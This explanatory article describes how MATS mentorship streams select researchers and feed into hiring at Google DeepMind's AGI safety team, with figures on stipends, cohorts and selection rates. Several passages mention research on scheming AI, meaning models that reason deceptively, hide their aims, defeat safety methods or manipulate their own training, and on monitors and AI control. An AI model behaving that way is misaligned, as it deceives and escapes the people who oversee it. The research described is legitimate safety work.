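# MATS and similar mentorship programmes as a route into Google DeepMind's AGI safety team

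## The programme, the lab team and independent alignment research

MATS is a research mentorship programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment with experienced researchers, usually for about three months. Some mentors work on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the lab has gone on to hire some participants. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

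### Alignment research and the people who do it alone

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. The main worry behind it is that a very capable system could pursue some other goal and be hard to stop. Some researchers do mathematics and philosophy. Others run experiments on existing models, or do mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal components to explain its behaviour. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The rest happens in universities, non-profits and government institutes, or at home.

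Independent researchers do alignment research without a post at any of these institutions. They live on savings or on grants from charitable funders, and have no employer to provide colleagues, computing power or a supervisor. SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, a call for applicants issued under the programme's original name, argued that many would-be researchers had the talent but had no network through which to find a mentor, no peers to discuss research with, no financial stability, or little tolerance for risk.

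The organisers had a programme to promote, but participants have described similar problems. Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022 and 2023, says in a testimonial on MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, that he would otherwise have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the maths. He had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. Dan Valentine, now at the AI company Anthropic, says there that his mentor advised on the direction of the research, got his group access to more models and computing, and introduced them to future collaborators. MATS chose which testimonials to publish, so they are better evidence of what a good mentor can offer than of what the typical participant gets.

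Mentored researchers still need an income. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that funding became a bigger obstacle for participants as the programme went on, and that publication record was an obstacle for over 60% of them at the end. A salaried job at a lab provides a steady income, and a paper written with a well-known mentor improves a publication record, so both would understandably appeal to someone living from grant to grant.

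### MATS

The programme began in late 2021 as a trial with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) organised it. SERI asked the mentors of a reading course on AI safety to recommend promising participants, interviewed those they named, and paid the ones it chose to spend ten hours a week for six weeks working through Hubinger's reading list. Each participant finished by condensing and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger judged the results to decide who would go on to two months of original work on problems from a list he had drawn up.

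SERI wanted more people to work on alignment theory and to help them move from a reading group to a job, ideally through contact with research organisations. MATS still describes its mission in much the same way, as finding promising people, giving them research experience, and connecting them with organisations, labs and mentors. Placing people in labs is therefore one of the programme's aims.

Philanthropy paid for the early cohorts. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $195,000 for MATS when it was a two-month programme. It recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. The programme grew much larger with the second grant. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 participants and 7 mentors for the first full-scale programme, which ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, California. Four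 years later, MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 120 participants and 100 mentors. In autumn 2026 the programme moved from two cohorts a year to three.

The programme started as SERI MATS, with "MATS" standing for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML is machine learning). By the call for winter 2023–24, it had dropped "SERI". For winter 2024–25 the full name was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and it is now Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Dropping "theory" from the name reflects a change in what participants do. Theory is now one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and a track for people founding new organisations. MATS now calls its participants "fellows", though "scholars" remains common.

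MATS has published varying counts of its participants. In its call for summer 2026, which closed on 18 January 2026, it counted 446 fellows over four years, but in a follow-up post three days before that deadline it reported "over 500 researchers" (MATS, 2026). It had reported more than 450 in three and a half years in an earlier call, for the ninth cohort. MATS then counted 527 alumni in its autumn 2026 call, and by September 2026 its home page listed 631 researchers who had participated since late 2021. MATS doesn't explain the differences, but some counts probably include people still on the programme while others do not. Any estimate of the share of scholars who ended up at a particular lab depends on which count is used, and the two figures from January 2026 alone differ by more than a tenth.

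Scholars receive a stipend for living costs and a separate computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget both rose during 2026, according to the terms MATS advertised for successive cohorts.

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
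| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 ($6,400 a month) | up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks, up to $16,000 on technical ones |

The application page for winter 2027, the most recent cohort to take applications, lists a single figure of $24,000 for computing, which equals three months at the lower of the two rates in the announcement. At either rate, a scholar can run experiments that would cost a large part of a personal grant.

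After the main programme, scholars can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research, with more autonomy. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of scholars continued into the extension. MATS estimates that extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time scholars spend there.

MATS mentors for summer 2026 included people from frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI), non-profits such as Redwood Research, METR and RAND, and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, compared MATS to an index fund. It holds a broad portfolio of ideas about how to make AI safe and tries not to bet on any one of them. Each scholar, however, joins a single stream, the group that works under a particular mentor or pair of mentors,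 and sees only that stream's research agenda up close.

### Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. In an early 2025 recruiting post, Google DeepMind described ASAT as its primary team for technical approaches to severe harms from AI, and said it had evolved from the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams. Its leaders then were Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. By July 2026 the lab described it as the team led by Shah.

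Google DeepMind's AGI safety team is small. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how many people were on the team, one of them replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on how one drew the team's boundaries. The summer 2026 MATS cohort alone was more than twice the upper figure. Only a small fraction of MATS scholars could ever have joined the team, but four or five hires would have made up about a tenth of it.

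In early 2025 the team's work had two themes, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment included mechanistic interpretability and amplified oversight, which looks for ways a weaker overseer can give good feedback to a stronger AI system. One method is debate, where AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Frontier Safety centred on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions to take. The team also planned to work much more on monitoring, especially of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

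That monitoring work had become a major area by the following year. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list it first, under agent control and monitorability, and credit the team with helping to persuade the field that chains of thought are worth preserving. The team continues to work on interpretability, amplified oversight and Frontier Safety. It also works on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model would misbehave given the chance, and does more theoretical research on what experiments can reveal about an agent's goals and beliefs.

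The biggest change is an area called deep alignment. For years the team had mostly avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to those that will speed up AI research that progress will carry over, so the team works with the Gemini groups to get its methods into production. The team has also changed its interpretability work, which in 2024 concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team tried them on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

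ASAT takes up new ideas fairly informally, at least on Shah's account in the 2025 post. Managers assign more of the work in Frontier Safety, but elsewhere on the team people choose their own projects. They have to convince Shah that the project could plausibly make AI safer, and they have to find enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. If his account is right, a newcomer could get the team to take up an unwelcome argument, provided Shah found it persuasive.

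Shah also prefers projects that use what a lab has and others lack, such as the best models and large amounts of computing, or that Google DeepMind will eventually want to build into its own practice. When a team member wants to do important work that fits neither description, Shah is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring at MATS. Around ten team members were doing substantial outside mentoring in early 2025, and over the previous year they had supervised about 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers. In 2024, Shah and colleagues had named seven of the MATS mentors: Arthur Conmy, Scott Emmons, Sebastian Farquhar, Victoria Krakovna, David Lindner, Alex Turner and Neel Nanda. Nanda has worked with about 60 scholars, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. Some of what these mentors supervise may be research that the lab has chosen not to do in-house, so MATS may not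 train scholars only for the lab's own agenda, although the mentors are still likely to pick topics they find promising.

### Similar programmes

Several other programmes prepare people for the same kind of job. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month projects. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind and other organisations. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into small teams that write a research paper under a supervisor. The Astra Fellowship, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, also matches people with senior researchers. ARENA, by contrast, is a course that teaches the programming and machine learning skills needed for alignment experiments, and people often take it before applying for a mentored programme.

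### What is in dispute

Supporters of the route from MATS into Google DeepMind say that it supplies the lab with researchers who have already proved themselves and who bring independent judgement. Sceptics say that it mostly selects people whose work already suits the lab.

A critical idea is a claim that a lab's plan or method is mistaken, insufficient or aimed at the wrong problem, and that would change the lab's work if accepted. An argument that the team should stop relying on sparse autoencoders would count, but a suggestion for training them better would not. Agenda match is how closely a candidate's research already fits what the lab is doing. It can change over time, so someone whose work closely fitted ASAT's interpretability research in 2024 might have been a poor fit two years later.

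A researcher can match the lab's agenda when hired and later criticise a central part of it, for example by joining to work on sparse autoencoders and then showing that they fail at practical tasks. The lab's recruiting allows for this. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they describe the team's approach mainly to attract candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about it, but they also report significant disagreement within the team about the details and the best plan. Evidence that a new hire's earlier work resembled the lab's therefore doesn't settle whether that person changed anything. To tell whether the route brought critical ideas into the lab or selected people who already agreed with it, one has to look at what new hires argued after joining and what the lab did in response.

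## How a mentoring stream selects researchers and leads towards a job

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has described in unusual detail how he picks the people he mentors. Admissions to his MATS stream are separate from those for the rest of the programme. Under the rules he published for applications due on 29 August 2025, successful applicants would finish the main programme about seven months after the deadline and could then stay for up to another year.

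### From a research task to a paper

The application is a piece of research. Nanda asked applicants to choose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, spend about 12 hours on it, and send him a write-up of what they had learned. They could take up to 20 hours, plus two more for a summary, and general study beforehand didn't count towards the limit. He strongly recommended using language models, because he wanted to see how well people would do with the tools they'd use in a real project.

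About 32 people then enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they prepare part-time, largely on their own initiative, by reading papers, going to talks and trying small projects with one another. They spend the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda decides who goes further mainly from their work in it. Everyone, including the two partners in a pair, is competing for about eight places. Nanda warned applicants that some people find the competition very stressful.

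The eight or so who get through spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, again in pairs, writing a paper. Each pair gets 1.5 hours a week with Nanda and some help over Slack. That adds up to six hours of his week for four pairs, which probably explains why the stream isn't larger. According to Nanda, almost all his recent scholars have published at least one conference paper as joint first author, although many of the stream's papers were too new to have finished peer review. After the 12 weeks, scholars can take an extension to finish the paper and sometimes write a second.

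| Stage | Length | People | Share who go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application task | About 12 hours | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Online exploration phase, ending in a two-week sprint | 5 weeks | About 32 | About 25% |
| Research phase in Berkeley | 12 weeks | About 8 | Unknown for this stream |
| Optional extension | 3 to 12 months | Unpublished | Unknown |

Nanda said only that scholars "often" take the extension. Across the whole programme, MATS reported that roughly 80% of applicants to the extension in recent cohorts got in. Since 75% of scholars continue, this implies that more than 90% applied, if both figures describe the same cohorts. MATS therefore turns few applicants away at this stage, and most of the selection happens before scholars arrive in Berkeley.

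The 25% figure understates what the exploration phase can lead to. In summer 2025, five people who didn't get into Nanda's research phase found other MATS mentors through the exploration phase, and he helped another eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. If that cohort also started with about 32 people, some 40% of them got a place on MATS. One of the alternative mentors is now Arthur Conmy, who took part in Nanda's stream before joining his team at the lab. Conmy interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. Nanda kept the five-week phase and its roughly 32 places for the following round (*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, 2025).

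### What Nanda looks for

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant forms a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the result clearly. Nanda also values technical skill, pragmatism, scepticism and "taste", by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions about them. Applicants could send him interpretability work they had already done, but he held it to a higher standard.

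Applicants don't need much past experience in the field. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before. Nanda listed the backgrounds of the 33 people he had taken over his four most recent cohorts: nine were machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven were undergraduates, five were former software engineers, and three were independent researchers. The stream is open to people working alone on alignment, but most of those who get in come from universities or other jobs.

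He wrote that any application showing strong research skill could succeed, but that he would be more excited about one on a topic he cared about, and he supplied a long list of suggested problems. By 2025 his interests had changed. He was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering a model and preferred to study its high-level traits, which he calls model biology, or to use interpretability for something practical. He also warned that people easily waste effort on sparse autoencoders when a simpler method would do.

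An applicant could do well under these rules by spending the 12 hours showing that a popular interpretability method fails, and Nanda would probably be pleased to learn it. But someone who thinks interpretability is the wrong thing to work on would struggle to turn that view into an application.

### How MATS scores applicants to other streams

Until recently, the other streams also chose scholars in their own ways. In mid-2025, mentors relied mainly on what applicants had written for the specific stream, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. For summer 2024, 12 mentors interviewed one applicant, mostly for 15 to 30 minutes each, and five accepted the applicant. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, this applicant concluded that machine learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. Nanda commented that his process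 relied heavily on a work task and had no interviews.

MATS introduced a central review for summer 2026. MATS (2026) assessed the results in an unsigned set of analyses, dated 10 May 2026 and built on the programme's own application records. A language model graded each applicant's materials, and for empirical research MATS combined the grades as follows:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

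Machine learning engineering made up half of technical execution, with software engineering at 30% and mathematics at 20%. MATS also adjusted the research grade for relevance. Applicants kept the full grade if their experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, but MATS multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone with top marks for research in a distant field would lose a fifth of the maximum total score. The discount depends on the match with a stream's topic, which may differ from the lab's agenda. It puts a good researcher with unusual interests at a disadvantage before any mentor has read the application.

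MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* concluded that these multipliers were close to optimal for predicting which applicants mentors would choose. This is weak support for the discount. MATS only tried values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it never tested having no penalty. Mentors' choices are also a poor measure of research quality if mentors favour familiar topics.

Of 2,203 applicants to MATS for summer 2026, 804 reached the stage at which mentors review applications, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Another 63 went on a waiting list. Before offers go out, each stream ranks the applicants it would like to take. The streams led by Google DeepMind staff ranked very few. Conmy ranked 7 of about 333, David Lindner 2 of about 306, Victoria Krakovna 7 of about 227 and Mary Phuong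 6 of about 222, according to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*. An applicant's overall chances are better than these rates suggest, because people who got this far applied to more than eight streams each on average.

Nanda and MATS's central review often picked different people. Of 23 people he had trained who also appeared in the main pool for summer 2026, 14 scored too low to pass the central screen, but at least one stream ranked 8 of those 14, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that most of the eight were ranked through Nanda's separate process. Their rankings therefore partly reflect his own earlier judgement, which makes them weak evidence that the research sprint finds talent the score misses. The cohort had only just started when MATS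 ran the analysis, so it could not show whether his picks do better research.

Later rounds have moved a little towards Nanda's approach. For winter 2027, MATS gives empirical applicants one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill before they choose their streams. Mentors then review applications, often with their own interviews and work tests, and MATS matches applicants with mentors based on both sides' preferences.

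### Who chooses the project

How much freedom admitted scholars get depends on the mentor. Conmy's stream is among the more open. He is broadly interested in directions that scholars are excited about, provided they improve AI safety tools, and he settles on a project by discussing ideas with the scholar. But he likes to be closely involved, and he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast, so a scholar who executes quickly but has few ideas about direction could fit in well.

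Phuong, who works on AI control (ways to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned), offers more structure. She proposes about five projects, asks scholars to look for weaknesses in them and flesh them out, and has each scholar choose one to own. She will also consider a scholar's own proposal if it sounds promising, but according to MATS's *Mary Phuong* page, she would be less useful as an adviser on it.

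In the joint Google DeepMind stream, where Krakovna is a mentor, the mentors propose the projects. Scholars read up on the proposals, question the mentors, and rank their preferred projects. The mentors then divide them into teams to satisfy as many preferences as possible. All the projects concern risks from scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. According to MATS's *Google DeepMind* page, examples include testing whether a model can reason deceptively, building better monitors, and trying to defeat existing safety methods. The mentors want people who generate good ideas for experiments "that align with the project plan" and who commit to the team's direction once the team has chosen it.

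On his MATS page, David Lindner tells scholars to expect a project from a predefined list, a team of two or three, and regular deadlines. He tells them not to expect to work on their own research idea, though they can refine the proposals during project selection and make most low-level decisions themselves.

It makes sense for a mentor to set the project, because twelve weeks is a short time in which to find a worthwhile question and answer it, and a newcomer may well choose badly. But a strong result from a set project is better evidence of skill and persistence than of whether the scholar can judge which problems matter, or would object to the mentor's choice. Even a project to defeat one of the lab's safety methods doesn't necessarily show a willingness to object, since the lab may have asked for it. A scholar who shaped the question with Conmy, or brought one to Phuong, has had more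 chance to show judgement about which problems matter.

### Applying to Google DeepMind

Getting a job on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team requires a separate application. In their July 2026 hiring post, Farquhar and Shah describe these steps:

1. The candidate applies online. The team strongly encourages a short note, with one paragraph on why the candidate would be a good fit and another on why they want to work there.
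2. Team members screen CVs and notes.
3. Those who pass have a short interview, designed so that heavy practice doesn't help much. It contains none of the standard coding puzzles common in the software industry.
4. A fairly small number go on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics. Candidates can use AI coding agents in all the engineering interviews, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who refuse to use them to fail.
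5. A very small number are invited to interviews that match them with a particular team.

The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Farquhar and Shah don't give applicant numbers or pass rates, so readers can't compare its selectivity with that of a MATS stream.

In its early 2025 recruiting post, the team said it wanted candidates to understand the basic case for alignment research and to be able to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet. It didn't expect a complete research agenda, hundreds of papers' worth of reading, or a PhD from people who could show comparable research skill. One example question was whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate that training, a possibility known as gradient hacking. The question has no correct answer. Candidates could ask what the term meant, and the interviewer would watch how they approached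 a confusing problem.

The team cares about some of a candidate's beliefs. Farquhar and Shah list "mission alignment" first among the qualities they want, ahead of initiative and teamwork. They describe the team as people who accept that AGI might come soon, that it could pose existential risks, and that they have a responsibility to do something about it. Because this is often hard to tell from a CV, they ask candidates without relevant work experience to explain why they want to move into the field. The mentors of the joint stream at MATS similarly want scholars who regard AGI as one of the most significant events in human history and want to dedicate their careers to making it go well.

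A person who thinks the danger is exaggerated would therefore have trouble at both stages. Someone who takes the danger seriously but thinks the lab is tackling it badly would pass the stated test of mission alignment, but the lab also wants candidates who are broadly enthusiastic about its approach. It is harder to know how interviewers treat such a person in practice, because the lab doesn't publish interview scores or reasons for rejection.

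### What a mentor can learn that an interviewer can't

Nanda has about 18 hours of scheduled meetings with each pair over 12 weeks, and has already seen their work in the sprint. The lab's interviewers get perhaps five conversations before team matching. The mentor also sees what an interview can't show, such as whether a researcher abandons a failing idea in time, believes a result too readily, or still gets on with a partner after two bad weeks. Nanda argues that researchers take a long time to learn to choose problems and design experiments because they get poor feedback on these skills. For the same reason, an interviewer would find them hard to test in an hour.

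MATS has some evidence that applications reveal little about how well scholars will do in the programme. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared application information with mentors' ratings during the programme for three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. The information included education and coding test scores and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' grades for publications and research independence. It accounted for about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The coding test was an especially poor predictor, with almost no relationship to mentors' ratings, although it helped predict who got into MATS.

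These figures probably make applications look less informative than they are, because everyone in the comparison had already passed selection and the weaker applicants were missing. MATS also did not test anything like Google DeepMind's interviews, which might be more informative than a CV and a coding score. Mentors rated scholars separately on research execution, subject skill, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but a single overall impression explained most of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who likes someone's research may also credit them with better judgement about AI risk than they have.

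Nanda describes his main role as lending scholars his research taste while they develop their own, so their papers also reflect his influence. He has some idea of how much of a paper's direction came from him, but a hiring manager who only reads the paper doesn't. His assessment of a former scholar should be more useful to the manager than the paper, if he can set aside his attachment to the project.

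### Whether mentoring gives an advantage in hiring

Neither of the lab's two recruiting posts gives MATS scholars a formal advantage. The posts don't mention reserved places, a shorter process or a preference for people the lab's staff have mentored, and the descriptions of the streams led by its staff don't promise any of these either. Farquhar and Shah describe outside mentoring as an investment in the wider field. Recruitment was also not among the benefits that mentors reported most often in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Those were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, and advancing AI safety and their own projects.

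Anthropic's mentors are more direct about where their stream can lead. MATS tells applicants that people in the Anthropic stream often go on to do long-term safety research at organisations such as Anthropic, which it lists first. This describes what tends to happen and includes no commitment to hire anyone.

The informal advantages are easier to see. A scholar from the joint stream will have spent months on the sort of problem the lab's interviewers ask about, and can point to the work as evidence of interest in extreme risks. Some scholars also meet the lab's staff in person. The 2024 extension cohort visited Google DeepMind's London offices, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. A mentor can also tell a scholar when the team is about to hire. This mattered in 2025, when the lab closed applications at the end of February and said it probably wouldn't hold another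 public round that year. The lab didn't say in either post whether it asks mentors for references or lets them take part in deciding whether to hire a former scholar.

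## The case for mentoring as a route into the lab

In a MATS survey about a career fair, the winter 2023–24 scholars were most interested in Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a reader who works in AI policy, doubted that most of them would be most useful there. Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda answered him in the comments on the cohort's retrospective, and their replies contain most of the case for sending scholars to lab safety teams.

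### Larger and more committed safety teams

Kidd thinks it is generally good when a lab's safety team hires a trained alignment researcher. He wants these teams to be larger, with members who have more research experience and care more about reducing the risks from AI. He believes MATS improves scholars in both respects, so labs get stronger applicants and hire more people. Senior researchers can also hire someone after working with that person for up to 6.5 months and seeing how good they are and how much they care about the risk.

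That period has grown since 2024. With a 12-week programme and an extension of up to a year, a mentor can now work with a scholar for almost 15 months, though mentoring is lighter during the extension. Written applications have also become harder to trust. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and transcribed as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah said that a deluge of AI-assisted applications had made CV screening so painful that his team was less likely to make open calls. The team had tried a test to catch applications written by language models, but perhaps 5% of the humans failed it too. The team did make a public call in July 2026, but a mentor's first-hand knowledge of a candidate matters more now that a polished CV is weaker evidence of ability. This favours scholars over able researchers who have never met anyone at the lab.

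Kidd's argument that better applicants lead to more hires holds only if labs lack good candidates rather than open posts. There is decent evidence that they do. In early 2025 Shah called people by far his team's biggest bottleneck. He guessed that any increase in staff of up to 25% would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that hiring managers had the money and the need, but found very few people who met their standard. They wanted recruits good enough to justify the time spent managing them, and ideally able to lead others soon. Still, Shah said in December 2025 that his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI, so a stronger pool may have added fewer people to his team than to theirs.

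The evidence that scholars are committed to reducing risk is weaker. Kidd cited mentors' ratings out of ten, where a 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by AI risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. The median scholar scored 8, and 85% scored at least 6. When another reader pointed out that many of the mentors worked at labs themselves, Kidd replied that lab mentors had given lower ratings, averaging 7.3 against 8.0 from other mentors. He thought this was probably both because they were more discerning and because they mentored more of the less committed scholars. The second explanation is awkward for his argument, because it would mean that the scholars closest to the labs were, on average, less committed to reducing risk, and he wants more of that commitment in lab teams. The ratings also can't show that MATS made anyone more committed, since Kidd didn't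 compare them with scholars' commitment when they arrived.

Some scholars might use their training to make AI more capable instead of safer. Kidd reported that 3.7% of the alumni MATS had surveyed said they were working on capabilities. He preferred that people doing this work care about the risks, but he accepted that this had to be weighed against the research skills MATS had given them. He also took seriously the worry that well-meaning young researchers might change their values inside a lab, or find it hard to warn others of dangers. MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture in labs.

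### Frontier models and experienced colleagues

Nanda admitted that working at Google DeepMind made him "obviously pretty biased". He argued only for joining alignment and similar teams, and agreed that it would be bad if scholars wanted to join capabilities teams. He thought it extremely important that whoever builds AGI has a world-class alignment team. He also argued that some alignment research requires direct access to frontier models, and that most scholars are early in their careers and can learn a lot from the high concentration of strong colleagues at a lab, particularly about engineering.

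He then compared this with what the scholars were working on. Interpretability accounted for 44% of the cohort, and the main places to do it outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the non-profit Apollo Research and some academic groups. Another 17% worked on oversight or control. Nanda thought oversight generally needed a lot of computing power and access to frontier models, but he was less sure about control. He thought highly of Redwood Research's control work but believed it wasn't hiring. He considered METR and the government AI safety institutes solid options for the 18% working on evaluations and demonstrations. His argument for joining a lab is therefore much stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

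It also depends on scholars wanting to continue the kind of research they did at MATS, which Nanda said was often but not always true. Kidd had noticed the same preference, and said it might be unsurprising given how strongly MATS selects people to work on a particular agenda. This strengthens the sceptics' case considerably, because it means that scholars' wish to join labs is partly due to how the programme picks them.

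Access to frontier models is a poor reason for interpretability researchers to join a lab. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that plenty of excellent interpretability research uses openly available models, which are now about as capable as the best models of a little while ago. He thought access mattered more for questions such as whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Shah conceded in early 2025 that research on a model small enough to run on a single chip goes faster outside Google, because Google's infrastructure makes even normally easy things moderately difficult. Access therefore supports Nanda's conclusion best for oversight, which was part of a 17% share, and least for the 44% in interpretability.

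Interpretability researchers have another reason to join the lab. In 2025, *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* advertised a new subteam that would use techniques based on a model's internals to make models safer in production, work that outsiders can't do on Gemini.

Shah's pitch for joining is that company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work done to make AI systems safe. He has as much at stake as Nanda, but his account of how Gemini is made gives some reason to believe him. Its developers must produce a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and handling many languages. A change meant to improve safety can damage something apparently unrelated. An outside researcher may well have the right idea but no way to learn why it breaks the product.

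### Outside work that doesn't need a lab

Shah used to think his team should work on whatever mattered most, since it hired very talented people and could do a better job than most other groups. By February 2025 he preferred to leave work that doesn't need a lab to outside collaborators and MATS scholars, because there was plenty of important work that suited the lab and the rest didn't look massively more important.

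About ten team members were mentoring outsiders at the time, and each had supervised about five researchers over the previous year. If the team still had 30 to 50 people, the mentors made up roughly a fifth to a third of it. Farquhar and Shah gave a similar rationale in 2026, writing that the team often has ideas for projects that gain little from being done inside a frontier lab.

Shah's policy is to give scholars work that the team has decided not to do itself, which counts against the claim that mentoring only extends the lab's agenda. A lab that wanted help with its own projects would give scholars parts of those projects. A scholar trained under Shah's policy could later join the lab with experience that its own staff lack. Farquhar and Shah also say they are happy that many of the people the team has advised have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK AI Security Institute.

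But the policy only determines where a project should be done. The mentor usually still decides whether it is important. For example, a mentor at the lab might think it vital to know whether models can hide their reasoning, see that a small open model would do for the experiment, and give the project to two scholars. The lab wouldn't be doing this work, but the scholars would still be following the mentor's view of what could go wrong with AI. A scholar who thinks that view is mistaken gains nothing from Shah's policy unless a mentor is willing to support work based on that disagreement.

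The numbers don't settle this either, because Shah didn't say how many of the roughly 50 researchers came through MATS, or how many of their 25 or so papers were on subjects the team would otherwise not have studied. Some of the papers could have been close to the team's own interests, since the joint Google DeepMind stream at MATS offers projects on monitoring and scheming, which the team also studies in-house.

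### Why a lab might want people who fit

People who defend the route tend to conflate two claims. One is that a lab needs staff who suit its work, so there is nothing wrong with selecting people whose research agendas match its own. The other is that MATS brings in outsiders who have independent judgement. The same person could offer both, but the claims need different evidence, and a lab that hires for fit has no particular reason to expect independence. In 2024, Kidd and Nanda made arguments that mostly support hiring for fit. They promised labs more people, better trained and more concerned about risk, and neither said that scholars would bring critical ideas.

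Shah has since made the case for fit more directly. "We have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do," he said in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, adding that the hard part was implementing them. Over the previous year or two, he said, his team's needs had shifted towards people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and away from people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. In early 2025 he had likewise written that he preferred "roofshots", meaning simple and clearly useful work done well, to attempts at a breakthrough. Farquhar and Shah also want the team's projects to feed into one overall approach, which is easier if the people doing them broadly accept it.

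Other employers seem to want something similar. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS interviewed 31 lab leaders and hiring managers and sorted the researchers they wanted into three types. Connectors start new lines of research by linking theory to experiment, iterators develop existing lines, and amplifiers manage people and help teams grow. Iterators were most in demand overall. Kidd said everyone wants to be an ideas person but very few organisations want to hire one. A commenter on the piece doubted that frontier labs universally need iterators more than the other types. Shah's description suggests that his team does need iterators most, with an emphasis on engineering.

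In the same post, MATS said it believed that funders also preferred to support a few established directions, including its own mentors' agendas, over many speculative new ones. If so, an independent researcher who turns down a lab job and lives on grants will still feel pressure to fit someone else's agenda.

Hiring for fit makes sense if the lab's plan is roughly right, but sensible-looking plans can quickly go out of date. Shah gave the example that, two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to add alignment research to the text that models learn from, to make models better at helping with it. The prevailing view is now closer to the opposite, partly because such text might teach a model to play a malicious AI or reveal which safeguards to evade. Shah was arguing against binding safety commitments, but the example is also a reason to be wary of hiring mainly people who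 will carry out the current plan. Farquhar and Shah acknowledge a drawback of this kind, that their focus on future systems has probably made the team late to useful work on present ones.

If the team mostly needs software engineers who can add a safety feature to Gemini without breaking anything, three months spent writing a research paper is a roundabout way to train them. MATS can still help, because Shah also wants research taste and conceptual ability. Someone has to design a good test of whether the feature works and notice when the team has tuned the feature to the test.

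### Independent judgement from outside

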